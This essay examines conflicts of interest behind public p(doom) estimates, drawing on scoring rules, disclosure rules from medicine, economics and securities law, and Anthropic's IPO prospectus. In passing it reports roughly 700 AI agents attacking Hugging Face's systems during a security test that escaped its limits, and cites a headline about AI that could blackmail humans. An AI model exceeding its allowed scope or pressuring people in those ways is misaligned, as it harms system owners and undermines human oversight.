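# Disclosing conflicts of interest when stating a probability of AI catastrophe

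## Why a speaker's interests matter when the probability cannot be scored

Researchers, executives and campaigners often state a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, and audiences often wonder what the speaker stands to gain. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on American television that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that people who warned otherwise "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported the remarks and noted that Nvidia supplies chips to much of the AI industry and had become the world's most valuable company as demand for AI rose. High estimates meet the same suspicion. Many people took an estimate above 10% from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, for fear marketing ahead of a share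 sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

One proposed remedy is for speakers to disclose their interests when they state the probability, as people in many fields already do. The case for disclosure is unusually strong here because the usual way to judge a forecaster, checking many forecasts against outcomes, does not work.

### Terms

A *stated probability* is the figure a person gives in public for an AI catastrophe. It may differ from what the person believes. People informally call a person's probability *p(doom)*, but they use the term in different ways. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people also count the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Time limits also vary, so two people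 who both say 10% may disagree sharply.

A *conflict of interest* is a stake that could sway a person's judgment or report, whether or not it does, so saying that someone has one is not an accusation. *Disclosure* means stating one's relevant interests where the audience reads or hears the probability. A list of shareholdings on another website would not count.

A speaker can have several kinds of interest at once. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November 2026 he called the probability of an existential catastrophe "close to zero", and Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported the remark together with Nvidia's pending purchase of the platform for $12.93 billion. Any shares he holds would be a *financial interest*, a term that covers pay, shares, options, fund holdings and family holdings whose value depends on AI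 companies or AI policy. Even if he owned nothing, he would have an *organizational interest*, because he leads an organization whose standing, budget and survival depend on how people regard open AI models. A charity that warns about AI may have no shares to declare but still have a *fundraising interest*, because it depends on donations or grants that may rise or fall with how large the risk seems.

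### Rain forecasts and extinction forecasts

Someone deciding whether to trust a rain forecast has little need to ask who pays the forecaster, because past forecasts can be checked against the weather. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 forecasts from The Weather Channel's website over 14 months and compared them with the rain that fell at 42 locations. The same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% matched the observed frequency of rain well.

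Bickel and Kim suspect that the low forecasts were so far off because the meteorologists changed the verbal description of the weather and an algorithm then picked a probability to match. A viewer who knows the forecasters' track record hardly needs this explanation, since they can read a 20% chance of rain as 5% or 6% whether a commercial motive or a flawed program produced it.

A much shorter record would be enough. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, and the figure is right, there is a 99% probability that between about 167 and 233 of those days will be wet, assuming the days are independent. If the true rate is 5%, only about 50 will be wet, and the error will be obvious. Meteorologists have far more than a thousand forecasts. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million from three providers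 over two years.

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction. It can happen only once, and if it does, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If the deadline passes safely, observers learn very little about whose forecast was better. Survival has a probability of 95% under a 5% forecast of extinction and 80% under a 20% forecast, so it is only about 1.2 times as likely under the first. A catastrophe short of extinction would leave people to score the forecasts, but too late for the decisions the forecasts were supposed to inform.

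Smaller incidents do not provide the data needed to score a probability of AI catastrophe. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems during a security test that had escaped its limits, and outside investigators reconstructed much of what happened. As Exame points out, measuring such failures helps engineers build protections but does not give a rate for a future catastrophe. Delangue's estimate of "close to zero" therefore remained a personal judgment.

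A forecaster's record on nearer questions helps somewhat. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that "superforecasters", people with better than average forecasting records, are probably closer to the truth about AI than the experts who give high figures. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she also attributes the wide spread of predictions to the fact that "we are clueless". Both remarks seem reasonable. Skill at forecasting next year's elections is evidence of care with probabilities, but it is weak evidence of accuracy about an unprecedented event, and weaker still if the forecaster has a stake in AI but had none in the elections.

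### What a false report would cost if someone kept score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is *strictly* proper if any other report has a worse expected score.

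The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. The penalty is (q − x)², where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance of happening.

| Report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Penalty the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
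| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.0700 |

The last column is 0.05 × (1 − q)² + 0.95 × q², which simplifies to 0.0475 + (q − 0.05)². The first term is the penalty that even an honest forecaster expects, because the outcome is uncertain. The second is the extra penalty for misreporting, which is zero for a report of 5% and 0.0225 for a report of 20%. Over a thousand such forecasts, a forecaster who believes 5% but reports 20% expects a total penalty of 70, while an honest forecaster expects 47.5.

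Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes 5% but understates it as 1% expects an extra penalty of only 0.0016, about a fourteenth of the extra penalty for saying 20%. The difference is smaller under the logarithmic rule, which *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) also lists as strictly proper. That rule's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the forecaster expects an extra penalty of 0.041 for saying 1% and 0.094 for saying 20%. A forecaster who says 0% faces an infinite penalty if the event occurs, whereas Huang faced no comparable risk when he spoke on television. Bickel and Kim advise weather forecasters to avoid 0% and 100% for a related reason, since a single contrary day would prove such a forecast miscalibrated.

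Suppose the speaker gains an amount b for each unit by which the report q rises, and cares about the quadratic score with weight w. The speaker then maximizes b × q − w × (q − p)², where p is the true belief, and the best report is p + b/(2w). (For a speaker who profits from calm, b is negative and the report falls.) The distortion depends on the ratio of b to w, so even a small stake can distort the report a lot when the speaker cares little about the score. When w is zero, the formula sets no limit on the distortion, and the only remaining limits are the speaker's conscience, the opinion of colleagues and what the audience will believe.

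Publicly stated probabilities of AI extinction are close to that last case. A scoring rule that gave every forecaster the same score regardless of the report would be weakly but not strictly proper, because an honest report would score as well as any other but no better.

Even where forecasts can be scored, scoring does not guarantee honest reporting. The standard result that scoring rewards honesty assumes that forecasters want a good expected score, and some want other things. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) explains that in a contest with a single prize, a weak forecaster may report overly extreme probabilities, accepting a worse average score for a better chance of a lucky win. A strong forecaster who is ahead may report overly moderate ones to protect the lead. But the organizers of a contest can at least check the scores afterwards.

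### How an interest reaches the figure

The simplest way for a speaker's interests to distort a stated probability is deliberate misreporting. A speaker might believe 5% and say 20%, or believe 20% and say 1%. Véliz suggests that for some people a high figure might be a marketing strategy, "at least in part". The motive need not be financial. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) repeats an older observation that experts with a reputation to build may overstate outcomes that they expect the consensus to understate. An advocate who thinks the public is too relaxed about AI could also misreport with a fairly clear conscience, and so could a skeptic who thinks the public is too frightened.

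It is not very plausible that AI companies invented the idea of extinction risk. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that the concern goes back decades and is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. His testimony is therefore strong evidence against the theory that companies made up the danger, but much weaker evidence against the suspicion that a speaker raised a particular estimate from, say, 3% to 10%.

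With *motivated belief*, the interest changes what the speaker thinks, and the speaker then reports it sincerely, so honesty does not protect against it. Véliz calls predictions "wishful", meaning that what people desire influences what they expect. She adds that technology executives with fortunes and bunkers may think themselves safer than they are, which would make a given level of danger easier for them to live with. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that his former colleagues' fears were earnest and not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Serazio is describing how a warning affects sales, not what caused the belief, but a person whose sincere view is also good for business has little reason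 to re-examine it.

*Selection* can skew published estimates even when every speaker is honest and careful. Suppose ten people in a field of 100 put the risk at 30% and the other ninety put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If all ten of the worried speak publicly but only nine of the others do, the average published figure is about 17%. Interests can contribute to this by affecting who joins the field and who finds it worthwhile to speak. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, makes a guess of this kind when he presumes that safety researchers make up most of the pessimistic end of a large survey. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to the podcast appearances, book deals and lobbying jobs open to people who speak out against AI companies, but adds that these do not invalidate the warnings. Selection can also lower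 the published figures if people who think the danger is serious decline to work at an AI company or leave it.

Disclosure addresses some of these routes better than others. A speaker who misreports is unlikely to admit it, and a speaker with a motivated belief cannot see the distortion, but both can disclose their stake. Disclosure reveals little about selection, because one person's statement contains nothing about the people who stayed silent.

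### Should the speaker matter at all?

Many people dislike examining a speaker's interests, and they have a respectable reason. An argument is sound or unsound whoever makes it, and attacking the person instead is the *ad hominem* fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that the present course of AI development would probably kill everyone, make this point in the book's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They ask readers to evaluate claims about what AI systems would want and be able to do, and say that nobody can settle those claims by arguing about "the schemes of corporate executives".

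Talking about motives can become a way to avoid thinking. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* criticizes the reflex of dismissing the warnings as an industry scare, though it shares much of the skepticism about the numbers. Huang showed this reflex when he said that the warnings made no sense to him, concluded that there must be ulterior reasons for them, and then said that he did not know what the motives were.

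The objection works well against someone who ignores an argument, but less well when the speaker gives only a number, because there is no argument to ignore. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how readers would respond to a claimed 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would want the evidence, since probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. A listener who moves toward Hinton's figure anyway is trusting his judgment, since there seems to be nothing else to trust.

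When a probability cannot be scored, a listener has to treat it as testimony, and its value depends partly on how reliable the speaker is. Suppose careful inquiry would support either a high figure or a low one, and the listener starts out thinking these equally likely. A speaker with no stake would say "20%" in 80% of the cases where inquiry supports a high figure and in 20% of the cases where it supports a low one. Hearing "20%" should then move the listener from even odds to four to one in favor of a high figure. If the speaker has a stake in alarm, and would say "20%" in 90% of the high cases and 60% of the low ones, the odds should move only to three to two. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but the example shows why it is not a fallacy to ask about a speaker's stake.

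The objection to considering a speaker's interests becomes stronger again as the speaker gives others more to check. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid impacts as an exception among existential risks because the system is purely physical, so past observations and a reliable model allow an estimate. An astronomer who hopes for a new telescope has an interest in a high estimate, but a rival can rerun the calculation and check it for errors without considering the astronomer's motives.

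At present, there is no suitable class of past events from which to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider several candidates, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and find that none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A speaker can still break the figure into steps. Someone might give a 50% chance that superintelligent AI arrives by some date, a 40% chance that its goals then conflict with human survival, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it, which makes 10%. This is more useful than a bare 10% because others can check the multiplication and argue about each step. But the three inputs are also judgments, and the speaker's interests can bias any of them. Readers can disregard the speaker's shares and salary to the extent that the inputs rest on published evidence,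 but otherwise they are still relying on the speaker's judgment.

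## Choosing a rule: what has been proposed and what existing rules require

Nobody appears to have published a full disclosure rule for people who state a probability of AI catastrophe. Such a rule would have to specify who must disclose, which interests count, how far back disclosure must go, and what happens to someone who omits an interest. A few writers have proposed or tried something narrower, and other professions have rules that could supply most of the missing parts.

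### Proposals so far

The closest thing to disclosure beside the estimate is a chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies William Leiss and Richard Smith's book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*. It shows people's published estimates on a scale from 0% to 100% and sorts the people into four groups, ranging from those who think external controls on AI will suffice to those who think nobody can solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. A dot marks a conflict of interest. According to the caption, this flag applies to people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI systems, and is "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty".

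In the chart's legend, the dot instead means that a person "builds or funds the systems in question". An investor who has never run an AI company meets this test but not the caption's, and so does an engineer who trains models at a company that other people founded. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk above 10%, would arguably get a dot only under the legend's test.

Neither test covers people just for being advocates or skeptics. The head of a charity that raises money by warning of the danger gets no dot, and neither does an academic whose book sales depend on doubting it. Readers will tend to assume that a person without a dot has no stake, and may therefore trust that person's figure more. Suppose a chart shows equal numbers of lab leaders who say 10%, advocates who say 60%, skeptics who say 1% and people with no stake who say 8%. The average is about 20%. A reader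 who ignores the lab leaders, the only people with dots, gets 23%, while one who could ignore everyone with a stake would get 8%. Partial marking therefore moves the reader's average further from the disinterested figure. With other numbers, it could move the average closer, but the reader can't tell which case applies.

The narrow test has the advantage of being easier to apply. Anyone can find out who founded a company, but few people publish their shareholdings, and the compilers were working from interviews, surveys, social media posts and other public statements. They could still have used a second symbol for "interests not known", so that readers would not take a missing dot to mean that someone had no conflict of interest.

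In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make a much fuller proposal, but for research papers. They found academics who disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests, apparently because they thought the funding irrelevant. They want journals to prompt authors, reviewers and editors for disclosures several times during publication, and to make clear when past funding, special access to data and collaboration count as conflicts. Journals would have to retract a paper if an author failed to disclose a conflict, and could bar a reviewer who failed to disclose one from reviewing. They also suggest that journals share databases of conflicts.

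Beyond journals, they see little reason why technology journalists should not routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry funding or resources. This would bring the question closer to where the public hears a probability. But it covers only scientists and only industry support, and journalists who ask would not have to print the answer. There is also a competing-interests checklist for research on language models, but it is meant for papers.

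People question the motives behind warnings of AI catastrophe far more often than they propose ways to deal with conflicts of interest. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction, signed by technology executives and by hundreds of people listed as AI scientists. The law professor Ryan Calo responded in Undark that a focus on extinction could suit the industry, since it costs companies less than repairing present harms and advertises the power of their products. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, and did not ask them to disclose anything. The published list disclosed their positions, but readers can't tell from a job title what shares someone owns or who their donors are.

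### Five rules from other fields

Medical authors, economists, stock analysts and congressional witnesses give opinions that audiences find hard to check, and each group has disclosure rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a standard disclosure form for authors. The American Economic Association (AEA) has a disclosure policy for its journals. Stock analysts are subject to Regulation AC, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Rule 2241, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The US House of Representatives has a "Truth in Testimony" requirement for witnesses.

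| Rule | Who is covered | Look-back period | Money threshold | Family | Non-financial ties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | Authors in journals that use the form | 36 months; no limit for support of the article itself | None | No specific question | Yes, including unpaid roles in advocacy groups | Deliberate omission is misconduct |
| AEA policy | Authors submitting to AEA journals | Three years | $10,000 in total from an interested party | Close relatives and partners | Unpaid posts as officer, director or board member | None named in the policy |
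| Regulation AC | Stock analysts, through their firms | No fixed period; past, present and future pay | None | No | No | SEC enforcement |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | Stock analysts and their firms | 12 months for most payments | None for the analyst's own holdings; 1% of a share class for the firm's | Members of the household | Any other material conflict | Fine, suspension or bar |
| House "Truth in Testimony" | Witnesses from outside government | 36 months for grants, contracts and payments | None | No | Fiduciary roles in interested organizations | Knowingly false statements are a crime |

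On the ICMJE form, authors list their ties to any third party, for-profit or not-for-profit, "whose interests may be affected by the content of the manuscript". An AI version would cover safety charities as well as chip makers. A researcher who left an AI company four years ago, before the form's look-back period, but kept the shares would list the shares and not the old salary, even if the job had shaped the researcher's views much more.

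The AEA policy defines interested parties more broadly, as anyone with a "financial, ideological, or political stake" related to the article. That would cover both a foundation that hopes to slow AI down and an investor who hopes to speed it up. Authors must also say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. The policy urges, but does not require, economists to follow the same principles in op-eds, newspaper columns, broadcast commentary and testimony. A rule for stated probabilities would need similar coverage. The policy's examples of financial support are consulting fees, retainers and grants. It doesn't mention shares, so an economist with a large holding of Nvidia stock and no consulting work could conclude that there was nothing to declare.

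Stock analysts are more like people who state a p(doom) than medical authors are, because both make public predictions from which their employers may profit. The SEC adopted Regulation AC in 2003, after investigators found that some analysts had praised stocks in public while disparaging them in private. An analyst must certify in each research report that it accurately reflects the analyst's personal views, and must state whether any pay was, is or will be related to those views. For public appearances, the analyst gives the firm a similar certificate every quarter. Under a similar rule for AI risk, a person who believes the probability of catastrophe is 3% but says 10% would have to sign a false statement. The certificate would not reveal whether a person's interests had biased a sincere estimate.

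Rule 2241 also requires an analyst who gives an opinion on a stock in an interview, or in a talk to 15 or more people, to disclose at that appearance any financial interest that the analyst or a household member has in the company. In written reports, the firm must also disclose investment banking fees that it expects to receive or intends to seek in the next three months. An AI version of the rule could likewise cover expected income, since a speaker who is negotiating a job at a lab has a stake before being paid. Firms must also publish a chart of the stock's price marked with the dates of their past ratings, which gives investors a track record that is not available for forecasts of extinction.

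The House requirement would reveal surprisingly little, though it sounds the most relevant. Witnesses submit a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants and contracts, and any money from foreign governments, related to the subject of the hearing. They also state whether they are fiduciaries, such as directors, officers or advisers, of an organization with an interest in that subject. The chief executive of an AI company would therefore disclose the job and any relevant government contracts but not shares in the company, and the director of an advocacy group would disclose the directorship but not the group's private donors.

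The AEA's definition of an interested party looks like the best starting point because it applies equally to alarming and reassuring estimates. The rule would need to add shares and options, and it should cover the household, as FINRA's does. Some exemption for small or indirect holdings seems necessary. Broad index funds hold Nvidia, and readers would learn very little if almost everyone with a pension had to declare a conflict. A flat $10,000 threshold is crude, since that sum matters far less to a founder than to a student, but it is easy to apply. Regulation AC's certificate of sincerity would take little effort to add.

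The penalties are harder to copy. FINRA can bar an analyst from the industry and a journal can retract a paper, but no one needs a license to state a probability of extinction. Any rule would depend on the editors, survey organizers, podcast hosts and conference chairs who publish the figures. In many cases, the most they could do is print "declined to disclose" next to the number, which might persuade some speakers to disclose.

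### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which contains a prospectus for investors. SEC rules require the prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky (Item 105 of Regulation S-K) and to show who owns the company (Item 403). The AI company Anthropic has already had to disclose both, in a filing that became public on October 26, 2026.

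Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks ...", particularly if people misuse or weaponize it or allow it a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledges that such concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers ...", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns an AI developer.

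In that last sentence, the company reports that some people are worried without saying whether it agrees. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that the filing plays down the danger. In September, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), on a site run by a content-marketing firm, had predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and liability. They often did, and Boston 25 News quotes several passages that end in harm to Anthropic's business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, which indicates how large the damage could be but not how likely it is.

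None of these accounts quotes a probability of catastrophe from the filing, and Item 105 does not require one. Nolan attributes a personal estimate of 10% to 25% to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which covered an earlier draft, also had to take its number from outside the prospectus, and used Hubinger's. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic amended the filing in early November and added more text on AI safety.

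A lawyer would have good reason to keep a probability of catastrophe out of a registration statement. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about such statements, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold, or for misleading investors by omitting facts about the basis of a sincere one. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and they presumably disagree about how likely extinction is. If the company printed 10%, investors could later ask whose belief that was and what it rested on. Those questions are worth asking about any stated probability, but a company can avoid them by giving no figure.

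The ownership table is much more exact. The seven co-founders each hold roughly 240 million Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The table includes some family holdings, so the entry for Daniela Amodei, the company's president, includes her husband's options and restricted stock units (promised shares). It also separates shares people own from shares they may acquire. Of the 9,497,900 shares listed for Krishna Rao, the finance chief, he holds 153,960 himself and the rest are options. Dario Amodei's entry includes 4,621,120 shares that belong to charitable accounts but that he can vote. Reed Hastings, a director, has 9,410 shares.

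Amazon was also to hold 14.7% of Anthropic, and Google 13.7%, after the public offering and an accompanying private share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. An executive at either company who states a probability of AI catastrophe therefore has an organizational interest in Anthropic as well as in a rival AI business, and few listeners would guess the Anthropic stake from the executive's job title.

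The prospectus omits most employees' holdings. Item 403 covers directors, the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the three other highest-paid executive officers, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Item 507 covers shareholders who sell in the offering, as all seven founders planned to do. A researcher such as Hubinger would normally fall outside both. The prospectus therefore lists exactly how many options Rao holds, though he is not known for a p(doom), but does not help readers who want to weigh Hubinger's estimate.

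Even for Amodei, the prospectus falls short of the disclosure needed here, because his shares appear in a long legal document, his probability appears in interviews, and no law requires him to mention one when he gives the other. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy. The company is pressed to be accurate mainly by investors, who can sue it, its directors and the underwriting banks over material misstatements.

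### What employees may say around an offering

Hubinger posted his figure on September 9, more than three months after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement. Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 restricts publicity in this period. Before the public filing, a company generally may not offer its shares, though it may gauge large investors' interest. Between the filing and the SEC's clearance, it may make offers, but written ones must generally be in a prospectus that meets the legal requirements. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, to include publicity that builds investors' interest. A violation, known as *gun-jumping*, can delay the offering or give buyers a right to their money back.

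Companies therefore choose their words carefully. Anthropic issued its June announcement under Rule 135, which allows only bare facts about a planned offering. When it later filed its S-1, it repeated in its announcement that it was neither offering shares nor soliciting offers to buy them, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*.

Whether Section 5 restricts a statement depends mainly on whether it promotes the shares and whether the company is behind it. The section has no special rule for employees and does not forbid anyone to discuss extinction. Two of the SEC's safe harbors, Rules 163A and 169, treat a communication as the company's if the company or its representative authorized or approved it beforehand. That would usually include a chief executive's interview but not a researcher's personal post. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview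 with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine published it shortly before the share sale. Rule 163A also protects a company's communications made more than 30 days before the public filing if they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating further during those 30 days. Hubinger's post came 47 days before Anthropic's filing.

None of these provisions requires an employee to disclose that they own shares. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to anyone who makes a materially misleading statement in connection with trading in securities, and that could include a post on X. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the speaker did say misleading. Someone who owns shares and says "10%" has probably not violated the rule, but might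 have if they added "and I have nothing to gain."

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act comes closer to a disclosure rule. Anyone paid by a company, underwriter or dealer to describe a security must disclose the payment and its amount, even if the description isn't presented as an offer to sell it. The SEC applies this to social media. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle charges that she had promoted a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing a $250,000 payment. The same principle would suit stated probabilities of AI catastrophe well, but the section doesn't cover them because they don't describe securities.

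These laws probably affect who speaks more than what speakers disclose. Lawyers commonly advise staff to say little before an offering, and State of AI argues that no underwriter would have wanted Hubinger's post in the headlines. If cautious employees stay silent, the public hears mostly from former employees and those willing to displease their employer. This could raise or lower the published probabilities, depending on who stays silent.

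### Which statements the rules reach

The table below applies each rule to someone who states a probability of AI catastrophe. "Stock opinions only" means that the rule covers analysts only when they discuss a company's shares, so it does not cover a p(doom) stated on its own. The last row is a label that a third party adds afterwards, as on the chart accompanying Leiss and Smith's book. Such a label can be added to a figure from any setting, but the original audience will not have seen it. The survey column is otherwise empty because the other rules place the duty on authors, analysts, witnesses or promoters, not on survey respondents. Survey organizers could fill that gap by adding a question about interests and reporting the results by group, which would also protect respondents' anonymity.

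| Rule or proposal | Post on X | Podcast | Paper | Survey answer | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | No | No | Yes, in journals that use it | No | No |
| AEA policy | Not mentioned | Urged, if it counts as broadcast commentary | Required in AEA journals | No | Urged |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues' proposal | No | Only if a journalist asks | Yes, for technology research | No | No |
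| Regulation AC | Stock opinions only | Stock opinions only | Brokers' research reports only | No | Unlikely |
| FINRA Rule 2241 | Stock opinions only | Stock opinions only | Brokers' research reports only | No | Stock opinions only |
| House "Truth in Testimony" | No | No | No | No | Yes, before House committees |
| Securities Act, Section 17(b) | Paid descriptions of a security only | Paid descriptions of a security only | Paid descriptions of a security only | No | Unlikely |
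| Prospectus ownership table (Item 403) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compiler's mark | If the compiler includes it | If the compiler includes it | If the compiler includes it | If the answer is public and named | If the compiler includes it |

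## Interests of people with money in AI companies, and which way they push

If Hubinger had added "and I own shares in Anthropic" to his estimate, readers would have learned that he had a stake but not how to adjust for it. Readers who think fear helps sell AI would expect the shares to push his figure up, while those who think fear brings regulation would expect the opposite. The *direction of bias* depends on how a warning affects the value of the shares, which is harder to work out than most people who allege bias assume.

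Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of its equity at the price set for its stock market listing in November 2026, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that as many as 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, is far more cautious and thinks that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in *vested* equity, meaning shares and options they already own. Both firms rely on models. The seven founders' stakes are better known. Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, puts each at about 1.3% of the company, worth about $24 billion after the first day of trading.

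### How a warning could make the shares worth more

One theory is that people who hear that AI might kill everyone infer that it must be extraordinarily capable, and conclude that a company close to building it will make extraordinary profits. In May 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, complained that Anthropic tried to grab headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accepted that people could reasonably worry about losing control of AI, but suspected the company of exaggerating the danger to serve an agenda.

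For a warning to raise Anthropic's value in this way, investors must also believe that Anthropic itself will own the powerful system and that governments will let it sell access. The warning also adds less when investors have other evidence of the company's value. A start-up with no product may need dramatic forecasts to persuade anyone that its technology matters. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. An investor can learn more from those accounts than from an employee's fears. Hubinger's figure was also about AI in general, so OpenAI and Google would have shared any appeal to investors that it created.

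A warning could also lead to rules that burden smaller rivals. If a government required safety tests that cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but it could be the whole budget of a start-up. A high stated probability of catastrophe makes such rules easier to pass, so an established company could gain from it even if the company objects to the rules.

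A reputation for safety can also attract staff and customers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted AI companies to compete on safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic predicts that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*), but it also admits that the returns on safety spending are unclear (reported by The Straits Times).

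Stating a high probability helps the company's reputation only if people conclude that the company is careful. Some draw the opposite conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

A company might also tolerate alarming posts because it can't easily silence people it recruited for their worry about AI. *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor's set of joke risk factors for the AI companies' listings, includes the risk that employees might leave if they could no longer frighten the public on social media.

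### How a warning could make them worth less

The most obvious danger to shareholders is a pause in AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If the government stopped the company from training new models, its growth would probably slow, but many of those bills would still come due.

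AI companies also have an interest in limiting their legal liability. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That allegation gives company lawyers a reason to dislike published probabilities. If a senior employee has publicly put the risk above 10%, the company will find it harder to argue later that nobody foresaw the harm. The legal department could therefore put pressure even on employees who own no shares.

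Talk of catastrophe might also scare customers. Hospital managers who read about AI killing everyone may hesitate to give an AI system access to patient records. There is little sign of this at Anthropic, whose revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended three weeks after Hubinger's post, which may be too soon for any effect to show.

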